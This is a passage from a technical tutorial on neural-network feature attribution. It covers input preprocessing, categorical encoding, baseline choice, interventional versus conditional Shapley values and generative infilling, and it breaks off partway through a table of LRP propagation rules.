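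Agreement is weak evidence for a similar reason. Katakam argues that judging methods by how well they agree is circular, since it rewards agreement whether or not the methods are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds consensus between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree about the finished network. This may be useful, but agreement produced by training doesn't prove that the explanations are correct.

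Averaging does reduce random error within a single method, such as the noise in LIME's samples. Averaging over retrained networks is also reasonable when the aim is to learn about the data, and Thomas and colleagues combined heatmaps from ten networks for each data set. But the average may not describe any one of those networks. If two features are near duplicates, one network may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate one mainly on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must then be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof, based on this conflict, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

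## Preparing the inputs and the units of explanation

Developers usually transform data before passing it to a network. They crop and resize photographs, turn categories into columns of zeros and ones, and convert measurements to z-scores by subtracting the mean of the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. An explanation makes sense only if the input goes through exactly the same steps. Suppose the average age in the training data was 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The network should then receive the value 2 for a 70-year-old. If a user passes it 70 instead, that value corresponds to an age of 750, and the explanation program will return attributions for it without any warning.

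The mean and standard deviation must also come from the training data. If a user recalculates them on a ward where the average age is 75, the model will receive the same 70-year-old's age as a below-average value.

An easy way to check for such mistakes is to compare the prediction computed in the explanation program with the deployed system's prediction for the same case. The two should agree up to rounding. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the attributions are correct, because two versions of a model can make identical predictions on every input and still produce different attributions.

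### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrate this by adding a constant to the inputs. A neuron in the first layer with weights w and bias c computes w·x + c. Add a vector m to every input and change the bias to c − w·m. The neuron then computes

w·(x + m) + c − w·m = w·x + c

With this correction in every first-layer neuron, the rest of the network receives the same values as before and returns the same output. The gradient doesn't change either, but gradient times input does:

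(xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + mᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The last term depends on how the developer encoded the data and has no effect on any prediction.

For f = 2a + b at a = 2 and b = 3, gradient times input gives a score of 4 to a and 3 to b, which add up to the output of 7. If we subtract 2 from both inputs and adjust the bias to compensate, the inputs become 0 and 1, and the function becomes 2a + b + 6, which still returns 7. The scores are now 0 for a and 1 for b, so the ranking has flipped. The other 6 points of the output come from the bias, which gets no attribution.

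Kindermans and colleagues tested the effect on a network that recognises white handwritten digits on a black background. The original network took images in which black was 0 and white was 1. They then made a second version of the network for images in which black was −1 and white was 0. Both versions had an accuracy of 98.3%. Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two, but gradient times input and a basic form of LRP did not. Gradient times input gives a score of 0 to any pixel with the value 0, which means the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes of the digit in the second. Applying SmoothGrad on top of gradient times input didn't remove the problem.

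They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the heatmap of a digit. For one chosen image, solving (xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ = sᵢ for mᵢ gives a shift that produces any desired score sᵢ, provided the gradient isn't zero there. A reader would notice such a shift by inspecting the preprocessing, but not from the heatmap alone.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem if the baseline shifts together with the input. The gradients along the path stay the same, and so does the difference between input and baseline, since (xᵢ + mᵢ) − (x′ᵢ + mᵢ) = xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the example, the baseline (0, 0) becomes (−2, −2), and the scores are still (0 + 2) · 2 = 4 and (1 + 2) · 1 = 3. If the user leaves the baseline at (0, 0), the scores are 0 and 1. On the digits, a black baseline image gave the same heatmaps under both encodings, but a baseline of zeros gave different ones because zero meant black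 in the first encoding and white in the second.

Kindermans and colleagues treat these changes as failures of the methods, but they can also be understood as the result of comparing the input with a different reference point. After the shift, an input of zeros stands for a = 2 and b = 2 in the original data. The input (2, 3) differs from that point only in b, so scores of 0 and 1 are correct. Gradient times input always uses zero as its reference, so users can misread its scores if they don't know what zero stands for after preprocessing.

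### Changing the units

Rescaling an input and shifting it affect different methods. Suppose someone records a in units ten times smaller, so that its value becomes 20 and the function becomes 0.2a + b. The gradient for a falls from 2 to 0.2, below the gradient of 1 for b. Gradient times input still gives a score of 0.2 · 20 = 4.

| Method | Constant added to the inputs | Inputs multiplied by a constant |
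|---|---|---|
| Gradient | unchanged | changed |
| Gradient times input | changed | unchanged |
| Integrated gradients, baseline always zero | changed | unchanged |
| Integrated gradients, baseline transformed with the input | unchanged | unchanged |

Ranking raw gradients across features is meaningless if one feature is in euros and another in years. With z-scores, each gradient is per standard deviation of its feature, so comparing them is more reasonable.

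Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, illustrate the last row of the table with house prices in New Taipei City. Their model was a Gaussian process, which also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and their baseline was the average house. The attributions for one house were identical with and without normalisation, although the input values looked quite different. This result holds when the same model is expressed in different units. But normalisation can also change how a model trains, so a network trained on z-scores may compute a different function from one trained on raw values.

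### Encoding categories

Categories such as red, green and blue need a numerical code. Label encoding numbers them 1, 2 and 3, which imposes an order that colours don't have. One-hot encoding creates one column per category and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Dummy encoding leaves out one of these columns, so the omitted category is coded as all zeros. Binary encoding writes each category's number in binary, with one column per digit.

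Suppose a model adds 3 points for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue. With one-hot encoding, the function is 3r + g. With dummy encoding that omits red, it is 3 − 2g − 3b. The predictions are the same, but for a red item, gradient times input attributes 3 points to colour under one-hot encoding and 0 under dummy encoding.

Integrated gradients gives the same total for both versions if the baseline is the average item. If the three colours are equally common, each column has an average of ⅓. For a red item in the one-hot version, the red column scores 3 · ⅔ = 2 and the green column scores 1 · (−⅓) = −⅓, for a total of 5/3. In the dummy version, the green column scores ⅔ and the blue column scores 1, which also add up to 5/3. This total is the difference between the 3 points for red and the average of 4/3. A separate score for "green" on a red item would confuse most readers, so users should add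 up the column scores and report one score for colour.

### Scaling and encoding in simulations

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, compared these choices on artificial data for which they knew the effect of every feature. The outcome was a sum of twelve separate effects plus noise. The features were either all continuous, with linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous effects, or all categorical, with 4 or 12 categories each. The researchers repeated every setting 200 times and measured the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test cases.

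For continuous features, they compared no scaling, z-scores and division by the largest absolute value. The networks predicted about equally well with all three. For piecewise linear effects, for instance, they explained 74% to 75% of the variance. But the attributions differed. Gradient times input and most forms of LRP did well with linear effects and worse with nonlinear ones, especially without z-scores, probably because zero is then no longer a typical value. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with average values as the baseline had high correlations throughout, as did methods that approximate Shapley values. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did poorly in all settings, as expected of methods that measure slopes.

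Label encoding also harmed the methods that use zero as their reference, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the encoding affected the networks too. With 12 categories, the networks explained 48% of the variance with one-hot encoding and 37% with label encoding. Koenen and Wright report the most accurate attributions with z-scores for continuous features and one-hot encoding for categorical ones, so these are sensible defaults.

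A high correlation in this test doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for an individual case. In the shift example, the scores for a were 2a before the shift and 2(a − 2) after it. These scores are perfectly correlated over many cases, but at a = 2 the first is 4, which ranks a highest, and the second is 0. Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the disagreement between methods comes from different baselines.

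Their last experiment supports this. Ten of 20 features affected the outcome, and each method selected the ten with the largest absolute scores. Plain gradients now did almost perfectly for linear effects. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with an average baseline did clearly worse than the Shapley-based methods, although the two groups had been nearly equal before. The simulations had no correlated features or interactions, so results on medical or financial records may well be worse.

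### DNA sequences

One-hot encoding causes a further problem for gradients, which Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, describe for DNA. Each position in a sequence has four columns, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T, and the four values always add up to 1. Take a network f and add a term for one position:

h = f + c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

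The bracket is 0 for every real sequence, so f and h make the same predictions and no amount of data can distinguish them. But all four gradients at that position are larger by c in h. Training leaves c undetermined, and the researchers found that larger random starting weights made this kind of noise worse. Their remedy is to subtract the average of the four gradients at each position:

corrected Gₐ = Gₐ − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T) / 4

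If f has gradients (2, 0, 0, 0) and c is 3, then h has gradients (5, 3, 3, 3). The correction changes both to (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

Majdandzic and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial sequences with known binding patterns, training each of four network designs 50 times. It consistently brought the attributions closer to those patterns. They also measured the angle between each gradient and the directions in which the four values still add up to 1. The angle exceeded 60° at about 5% to 15% of positions, so the noise is common.

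The evidence is weaker on real data. For networks that predict where proteins bind, the researchers had no correct attributions to compare against, so they used the average over 50 networks. They also chose some of the displayed sequences because the correction produced a convincing picture. Still, there is little reason to leave the correction out, since it takes one line of code and rarely made a heatmap look worse.

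The correction does not change integrated gradients if the baseline is a real sequence and the user adds up the four columns. The changes from baseline to input then sum to zero at each position, so any constant in the gradients cancels. With an all-zeros baseline, which *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* compares to a black image, the changes sum to 1 and the noise remains.

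Another option is in silico mutagenesis, which replaces each base in turn with each of the three alternatives and records how the prediction changes. Every altered input is still a valid sequence, as Majdandzic and colleagues point out, so the method needs no correction. A sequence of 200 bases takes 600 runs. However, *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* notes that single mutations don't reveal interactions between bases. Testing every pair of mutations in the same sequence would take 179,100 runs.

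### Colour and images

The direction of the pixel scale can affect attributions, as can its starting point. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and measured how much attribution fell on a bright, translucent watermark. In the usual encoding, where 1 is brightest, the watermarked area received about twice as much attribution per pixel as the whole image. They repeated the experiment with 1 as darkest. Accuracy was equivalent, but adding the watermark now lowered the area's share of attribution for one form of LRP and for GradientSHAP, which averages integrated gradients over several baselines. The share also fell for integrated gradients in two of the three training conditions. Another form of LRP and an older method called deconvolution still marked the watermark strongly. Clark and colleagues conclude that GradientSHAP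 and the affected form of LRP are highly sensitive to raw pixel values.

Developers sometimes convert other data into images, and then they must also choose how to encode it. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two networks on drawings of single heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs), one on black-and-white drawings and the other on drawings with colour filling the area under the part of the curve that matters for a dangerous heart rhythm. On new patients, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 with colour and 0.72 without. At the first visit, the attributions of seven of the eight methods fell more often on the relevant part of the curve with colour, and those of all eight changed less under small disturbances.

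These results don't show that colour generally improves explanations. The researchers chose the colours using the same medical risk chart that supplied the labels, so the colours made the correct label easier to infer. The test of location also gave higher scores to attributions in the region they had coloured. They trained only one network per version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

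If a medical image is larger than the network's input, the user can shrink it, which may erase small lesions, or move the network across it in overlapping windows and add up the attributions. A pixel in the middle then belongs to more windows than one in a corner and can get a higher total for that reason alone.

### Signals in time and in frequency

An ECG or EEG can also go into a network as a plain series of measurements. An explanation then has one score per time point, which suits a brief event such as a spike better than a rhythm, because the evidence for a rhythm is spread over the whole recording. Hutchinson and colleagues mention earlier work that calculates attributions in another domain, such as frequency, without changing the network.

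For example, suppose a signal has two measurements, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the network computes f = x₁ − x₂ = 2. Gradient times input gives them scores of 3 and −1. The same signal can be described by its average u = 2 and its swing v = 1, where x₁ = u + v and x₂ = u − v. The function is then f = 2v, so the average scores 0 and the swing scores 2. Both sets of scores sum to 2, but the second shows that the network responds only to the swing.

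For longer signals, the Fourier transform splits the series into waves of different frequencies with strengths c₁, c₂ and so on. If B(t, k) is the value of wave k at time t, the gradient for its strength is

∂f/∂cₖ = Σₜ B(t, k) · ∂f/∂xₜ

The user places the inverse transform in front of the trained network as an extra fixed layer and applies the explanation method to that layer's inputs, with no retraining. The result shows which frequencies mattered but not when, and a single spike in the recording spreads over almost all frequencies. If both frequency and timing matter, the user can split the recording into short segments and transform each one separately.

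### Grouping features

Users can add up scores over regions, heartbeats, related blood tests or the pieces of a word, just as they add up the scores for the columns of a category. Grouping also helps when inputs are near duplicates. Suppose two blood pressure readings are both 3 (in some unit), and one network computes 2x₁ while another computes 2x₂. The readings' scores are (6, 0) in the first network and (0, 6) in the second, but the total for blood pressure is 6 in both.

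For integrated gradients, the sum of the scores of a group's features equals the score the group would get as a single feature. This isn't always true of Shapley values. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, each feature gets ⅓, so the first two get ⅔ together. If the user treats those two as one feature from the start, only two features share the output, and the pair gets ½. A report should therefore state whether the user grouped the features before or after the calculation. For occlusion, the user should remove the whole group at once, because removing redundant features one at a time can miss their effect.

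Large groups also tend to get large totals. If a background of 40,000 pixels has an average score of 0.001 and an object of 10,000 pixels has an average of 0.003, the totals are 40 and 30, so the background ranks first by total even though the object's average is three times as high. The total measures how much of the output a region accounts for, while the average shows where attribution is concentrated. It is best to define the groups before seeing the heatmap, because afterward it is easy to draw boundaries that support a favourite interpretation.

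### Displaying the scores

After calculating the attributions, drawing a heatmap still requires choosing how to combine the scores of each pixel's colour channels and whether to keep their signs. Many programs ignore the signs. If a pixel's channels score +5, −4 and 0, the scores sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 9. Clark and colleagues averaged absolute values over the channels, and absolute values are suitable for measuring the overall strength of attribution. But in a heatmap meant to explain why a network chose "husky", they make evidence against the class look like evidence for it. Showing only positive scores hides the evidence against the class.

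Clipping sets all scores above a limit to that limit. Without it, a few extreme pixels can make the rest of the heatmap look blank. But clipping a 224 by 224 heatmap at the 99th percentile gives about 500 of its 50,176 pixels the same colour, however much their scores differ. Programs also often stretch each heatmap to fill the colour range, so a heatmap whose largest score is 0.1 looks as striking as one whose largest score is 10. Heatmaps meant to be compared need the same limits.

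Smoothing makes patterns easier to see, but it can spread attribution to places that had none. If neighbouring pixels have scores of +5 and −5, blurring turns both into roughly 0, but taking absolute values before blurring produces a solid bright patch. Enlarging a coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph gives it smooth outlines that were not in the original map.

For signed scores, the colour scale should have a neutral colour at zero and equal limits on both sides. If a program stretches a blue-white-red scale from −1 to 9, white falls at 4 and a score of +3 appears blue, as if it were negative. Rainbow scales create apparent borders where the hue changes quickly, even if the scores change gradually. Multiplying the photograph by the heatmap can hide high scores, because dark pixels stay dark. It is safer to show them side by side, with a labelled colour bar.

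## Choosing a baseline and a way to remove features

An attribution compares the model's output for one input with its output for a baseline input, so changing the baseline changes the question. For example, suppose f(x) = x and a person has x = 2, which is also the average of x in the data. The attribution to x is 2 if the baseline is zero and 0 if the baseline is the average. Both are correct, because the value of x accounts for this person's whole output but does not set them apart from the average person.

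Koenen and Wright show the same effect in a trained network. One of their simulated features had an average of 2 and added its value to the outcome. Its attributions centred on about 2 with a baseline of zeros but around 0 with the average as the baseline, so the choice of baseline could make the same feature look important or irrelevant.

For a linear model with weights wᵢ and baseline x′, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, give the general rule:

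Rᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

In a linear model, wᵢxᵢ is the contribution of feature i only when the baseline is zero. Gradient times input and the basic form of LRP have this zero baseline built in, so people who use them are using a baseline even if they never chose one. LIME makes a more local comparison than Shapley values do. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, explain this with a model that predicts a driver's risk of a crash. Shapley values divide up the difference between one driver's predicted risk and the average over all drivers, while LIME uses the average over similar drivers.

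### One prediction, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues used climate simulations to test how much the baseline matters. They trained a small network to take a 10,512-pixel map of one year's temperatures and estimate the global temperature that remains after natural fluctuations average out. For a simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C. They then explained this estimate against four baselines.

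| Baseline | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Regions with the strongest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | the tropics and subtropics, up to 55° north and south |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | land and mid-latitude oceans, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | the North Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
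| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and two ocean regions |

The Himalayas matter a great deal when the baseline for 2022 is the nineteenth century. If a climate scientist had used a baseline of 0°C everywhere out of habit, the Himalayas would not have mattered, and the explanation would have shown only that the tropics are warm.

Mamalakis and colleagues found that integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast way to approximate Shapley values for neural networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. They therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines. Their network was small and nearly linear, though, and the maps may well differ more for larger networks with strong interactions.

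### The usual options

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or a black image | Why this output and not the output for zeros? | features with the value zero get no attribution |
| Average input | What sets this case apart from the average? | the average may not resemble any real case |
| Blurred copy of the input | What does the fine detail contribute? | smooth areas get little attribution |
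| Shuffled sequence | What does the order contribute? | effects of overall composition disappear |
| Sample of real cases | Why does the output differ from the average output for these cases? | the answer depends on which cases the user includes |

A baseline of zero can hide a feature's importance when zero is itself a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives a blood sugar of 0 no attribution, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, even though that level would be fatal. Similarly, a black baseline image gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that a black baseline can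 also give a dark lesion in a medical image no importance.

Choosing another constant colour only moves the problem to that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues considered using the image that differs as much as possible from the input. This avoids the problem, but the image contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise is another option, but any pixel that happens to resemble its random counterpart gets too little attribution, so the user needs to average over many noise images. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that a noise image is unlike anything the network has seen, and argues that the resulting explanations are no more meaningful than those from a zero baseline.

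An average baseline is easy to calculate, but it may be an impossible input. Suppose that x is the deviation of blood sugar from its healthy level, that the risk is f = x², and that half of a clinic's patients have x = −2 and the other half x = 2. The average is x = 0, the healthy level, but none of the patients has it. For a patient with x = 2, the attribution to x is 4 if the baseline is the average and 0 if it is any actual patient, because all the patients have the same risk.

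Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, met this problem with a network that forecasts the Lorenz system, a set of three equations. The system never reaches the state where all three variables are zero. After standardisation, zero is the average state, which may not be a possible state either. They suggest that a weather forecaster could instead use the usual conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast, depending on the question.

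Blurring removes detail from a photograph, and people readily understand the result as missing information. However, blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so edges and textures get most of the attribution. A stronger blur removes more information, but *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that in the limit it turns the whole image into its average colour. The baseline then has the same problem as any other constant colour.

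For DNA, users often choose a shuffled copy of the sequence as the baseline. Shuffling keeps the number of each base but destroys most binding patterns, so the comparison shows what the arrangement contributes. It misses any reliance on the overall share of G and C, which shuffling leaves unchanged. If the four bases are equally common, about a quarter of the positions keep their original base in any one shuffle, and integrated gradients gives those positions a score of zero. Averaging over ten or more shuffles largely solves this problem and also dilutes the effect of any binding pattern that a shuffle creates by chance.

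Using a sample of real cases as the baseline avoids most of these difficulties. The user can calculate integrated gradients against each case and average the results. A version called expected gradients instead averages over random draws of a case and a point on the path. With either method, the attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output for the sample. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients to reach the correct total.

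The explanation still depends on which cases are used as the baseline. Suppose a bank's model adds one point for every €1,000 of income. An applicant earns €40,000, the average applicant €35,000 and the average approved applicant €50,000. The applicant's income contributes +5 points relative to all applicants and −10 relative to approved ones. A rejected applicant probably wants the comparison with approved applicants.

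Mamalakis and colleagues think one baseline should be enough for a classifier, because its classes already define the alternatives. They recommend an input with no signal, for which the network favours no class. Limiting a classifier to one baseline seems too strict, since the bank's comparisons with all applicants and with approved applicants are both useful. Neutral inputs are also hard to find. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave image networks commonly used baselines as the entire input, and the networks confidently predicted particular classes for most of them.

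*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a baseline that resembles the data and lies on the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. On artificial data with two features, a baseline inside the data gave only positive attributions, while one outside the data gave both positive and negative ones. Attributions with a single sign are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. Different points on the decision boundary can also give different attributions.

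### Tests on images

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that the network Inception V4 had classified correctly. They replaced the pixels ranked highest in each heatmap and measured how fast the network's score fell. Baselines of uniform noise and of training images did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that its success came partly from the match between baseline and test. When the researchers instead replaced a box around the centre of each heatmap, all the baselines performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random heatmaps. They declined to name a best baseline.

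In later results, the ranking of baselines also varies with the method and the network. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores from a test that deletes and inserts pixels in 500 photographs, using the network ResNet-18. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, where higher is better. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from baseline to input, reversed the order, scoring 0.345 with zero, 0.325 with the average colour and 0.314 with the blurred copy.

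*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines and finds that their effects depend on the network. Changing the baseline from zero to the average colour lowered one measure of instability from 1.60 to 1.41 for one network but raised it from 1.07 to 2.74 for another. A baseline that performed best in a benchmark on a different network is therefore not a safe default.

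### Absent features in Shapley methods

The definition of the Shapley value doesn't specify what should replace absent features. One option is to use the values from a single baseline input. Another is to use a sample of real cases, which can be done in two ways. Sarpong and Commey note that these two ways give the same result only if the features are independent.

The interventional approach draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones. Let x_S be the known values and X_rest the absent features. Then

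v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional approach draws the absent features only from cases that match the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

To remove a patient's body weight while keeping their height of 190 cm, the interventional approach fills in body weights from all patients, including small children, whereas the conditional approach uses only those that occur among people of that height.

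Suppose a model computes f = a, and a second feature b is always an exact copy of a. Both features average zero, and both equal 1 in the input being explained.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Knowing b does nothing to the interventional value because the program still draws a at random. Under the conditional approach, b = 1 reveals that a = 1. With two features, the Shapley value of b is

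φ_b = ½ · [v(b) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(a, b) − v(a)]

This gives b an attribution of ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0 under the interventional approach and ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½ under the conditional one. The attributions for (a, b) are therefore (1, 0) under the interventional approach and (0.5, 0.5) under the conditional one.

The difference shrinks as the correlation weakens. If a and b are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of r, the conditional attributions are (1 − r/2, r/2), so with r = 0.2 they are (0.9, 0.1).

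### The case for each

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional approach with a similar example. The model does not use b, so in their view an explanation should give b a score of zero. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what happens when someone sets one input by hand. Setting one input does not change the others, so the program should draw the others independently of it. This requires no theory of how the features influence each other in the world.

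The original theory of SHAP defined v conditionally. The software used interventional values as an approximation because conditional values are hard to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional values are the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to bring the approximation closer to the conditional values were making SHAP worse.

Aas and colleagues hold that v(S) should be the best guess at the model's prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the guess that minimizes expected squared error. Kernel SHAP instead assumes that the features are independent, and they write that this can give very wrong explanations when features are strongly dependent, even for a linear model. But they judged accuracy by closeness to the conditional Shapley values, so their experiments can't show whether those are the right values to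 aim for.

Higgs and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Frye and colleagues for a further objection to the interventional approach: it runs the model on combinations of values that don't occur in the data, which can make explanations misleading. A variation on the example shows how. If b is always a copy of a, the following three models make the same prediction for every real case:

| Model | Interventional attributions (a, b) | Conditional attributions (a, b) |
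|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 5b − 4a | (−4, 5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The interventional attributions correctly distinguish the three formulas, but only by using inputs that never occur. The conditional attributions depend only on the models' outputs on real cases, so they can't show which formula the program contains.

The better approach depends largely on whether the correlation might break. Suppose a and b are readings from two sensors that normally agree. An engineer who worries that sensor b will fail needs the interventional values, because the models a and 5b − 4a would behave very differently if it did. A researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease will find the conditional values more useful.

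Audits for discrimination can require either interventional or conditional attributions. Suppose a lender's model does not use gender but uses a feature closely correlated with it. The interventional attribution for gender is zero, which is correct if the auditor wants to know whether the model uses gender as an input. The conditional attribution is not zero, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers welcome this because they want to measure the information a feature carries. The auditor could not determine from either number alone whether the lender discriminates.

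The word "interventional" can mislead. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that it refers to interventions on the program's inputs and ignores causes in the real world. The paper proposes a version that takes those causes into account. For f = a, if b causes a in the world, then setting b to 1 also sets a to 1, and the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). If a causes b, setting b doesn't change a, and the attributions are (1, 0). To use this version, the user must know the direction of cause and effect, which is often what researchers are trying to find out.

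### Working with correlated features

Users can often avoid this choice by grouping dependent features. In the example, a and b together get 1 under both approaches. More generally, if users treat each group as a single feature and the groups are independent of one another, the interventional and conditional values are the same. Aas and colleagues also recommend reporting one total for each group of dependent features. However, the total doesn't show which features in the group the model uses.

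Some researchers remove correlated features before training. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of monsoon storms in which the researchers removed features until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. Removing correlated features makes the attributions easier to interpret, but it produces a different model, so it can't help explain a network already in use.

### Off-distribution inputs

Training constrains a network's output only for inputs like those in the training data, so the output for other inputs can be almost anything. In the example, if a and b are always both 1 or both −1, the model 5b − 4a returns 1 or −1 for every real case. For the impossible input a = 1, b = −1, it returns −9, and this value has the same weight as the others in the interventional average.

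Integrated gradients, like occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP, can evaluate the network on unrealistic inputs, such as an image partway between solid black and a photo of a dog. A realistic baseline is not enough to prevent this, because the straight path between two real cases can still pass through inputs that make no sense.

Picard and colleagues tested 11 common replacements, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels, on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to see whether any avoids the problem. They measured how much of the network's evidence each one removed and how far the altered images were from the training images in the network's representation. Replacements that removed more evidence tended to push the images further from the training data.

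### Generative infilling

Generative infilling uses a second model, trained on similar data, to replace a deleted region with realistic content that fits the rest of the input. For example, it might replace a dog with grass rather than a grey square. This applies the conditional approach to images, since the replacement depends on what remains visible.

Realistic filling can hide what the network uses. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Suppose its husky score is the share of the picture covered by snow, which is 60%. If the user deletes the snow, the infilling model uses the remaining picture of a husky in winter to fill the snow back in. The score stays at 0.6, so the snow gets an occlusion score of 0, even though it is the only feature the network uses. If the user deletes the husky, the infilling model fills that area with snow too,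 the score rises to 1, and the husky gets an occlusion score of −0.4.

The score of 0 is defensible in the conditional sense, because the snow added no information beyond what was in the rest of the picture. But an engineer looking for shortcuts would draw the wrong conclusion from it. A crude grey patch could be more informative for that engineer than a realistic one, even though it is off-distribution.

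The infilling model also adds its own errors. One trained mostly on healthy lungs may replace a tumour with healthy tissue, which is useful for a comparison with health, but it may do the same to harmless scars. One trained on hospital patients may draw a new lesion where there was none. The change in score then depends on both the infilling model and the model being explained, and the heatmap does not show which of them caused it. Tabular data has a similar problem. If b is an exact copy of a, but the user's model of the data puts their correlation at only 0.5, the conditional attributions are (0.75, 0.25) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

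Anyone who uses infilling should generate several fillings for each gap, inspect many of them, and repeat some explanations with a different infilling model. If the attributions change substantially, they depend on the infilling model as well as the network.

Picard and colleagues instead generate an image for which the activations in the network's last internal layer are close to zero, and use its pixels as the replacement. This image removed evidence while staying closer to the training data than the standard replacements did. However, they calculated both measures from the network's activations and designed the image to make those activations vanish, so some of the advantage comes from the design. A new image also has to be generated for each network, and it doesn't help a person understand what the prediction is being compared with.

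### A procedure

1. Write down the question in the form "Why this output and not that one?" and choose an input, or a sample of inputs, that represents the alternative.
2. Run the model on the baseline. If the question assumes an average patient or an undecided classifier, check that the output fits.
3. For Shapley methods, decide whether the question concerns the program's use of its inputs or the information they carry, and choose interventional or conditional values accordingly.
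4. Inspect a few dozen of the altered inputs. If many are impossible, group the dependent features or try another replacement.
5. Use the same baseline for all methods in a comparison.
6. Repeat the analysis with a second defensible baseline, and report which features change their sign or move into or out of the top ranks.

Using a second baseline is defensible if the user can say what question it answers before seeing the attributions. Trying ten baselines and keeping the most convincing heatmap would select for plausibility. When the two baselines give different results, the user should report both. In the bank's case, that means reporting that the applicant's income raised the score by 5 points compared with all applicants and lowered it by 10 points compared with approved ones.

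## Setting propagation rules, integration steps and sample sizes

After choosing a target output and a baseline, the user still has to set the method's parameters. Some affect only accuracy, such as the number of steps along the path in integrated gradients. For a given baseline, this method has one correct result, and more steps generally bring the calculation closer to it. Other parameters change what the method calculates, such as the propagation rules in LRP and the amount of noise in SmoothGrad. The user needs a reason for choosing a particular rule or noise level, because the right one can't be found by using more computing time.

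### LRP's propagation rules

LRP passes the output score back through the network as relevance, and each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼ to the neuron above, it contributes cⱼ = aⱼwⱼ to that neuron's sum. Let z be the total of all contributions, R the relevance of the neuron above, cⱼ⁺ = max(cⱼ, 0) and cⱼ⁻ = min(cⱼ, 0). The last column of the table applies each rule to a neuron that receives contributions 2, 1 and −1 and has relevance 2, ignoring biases.

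| Rule | Share of neuron j | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | cⱼ / z · R | 2, 1, −1 |
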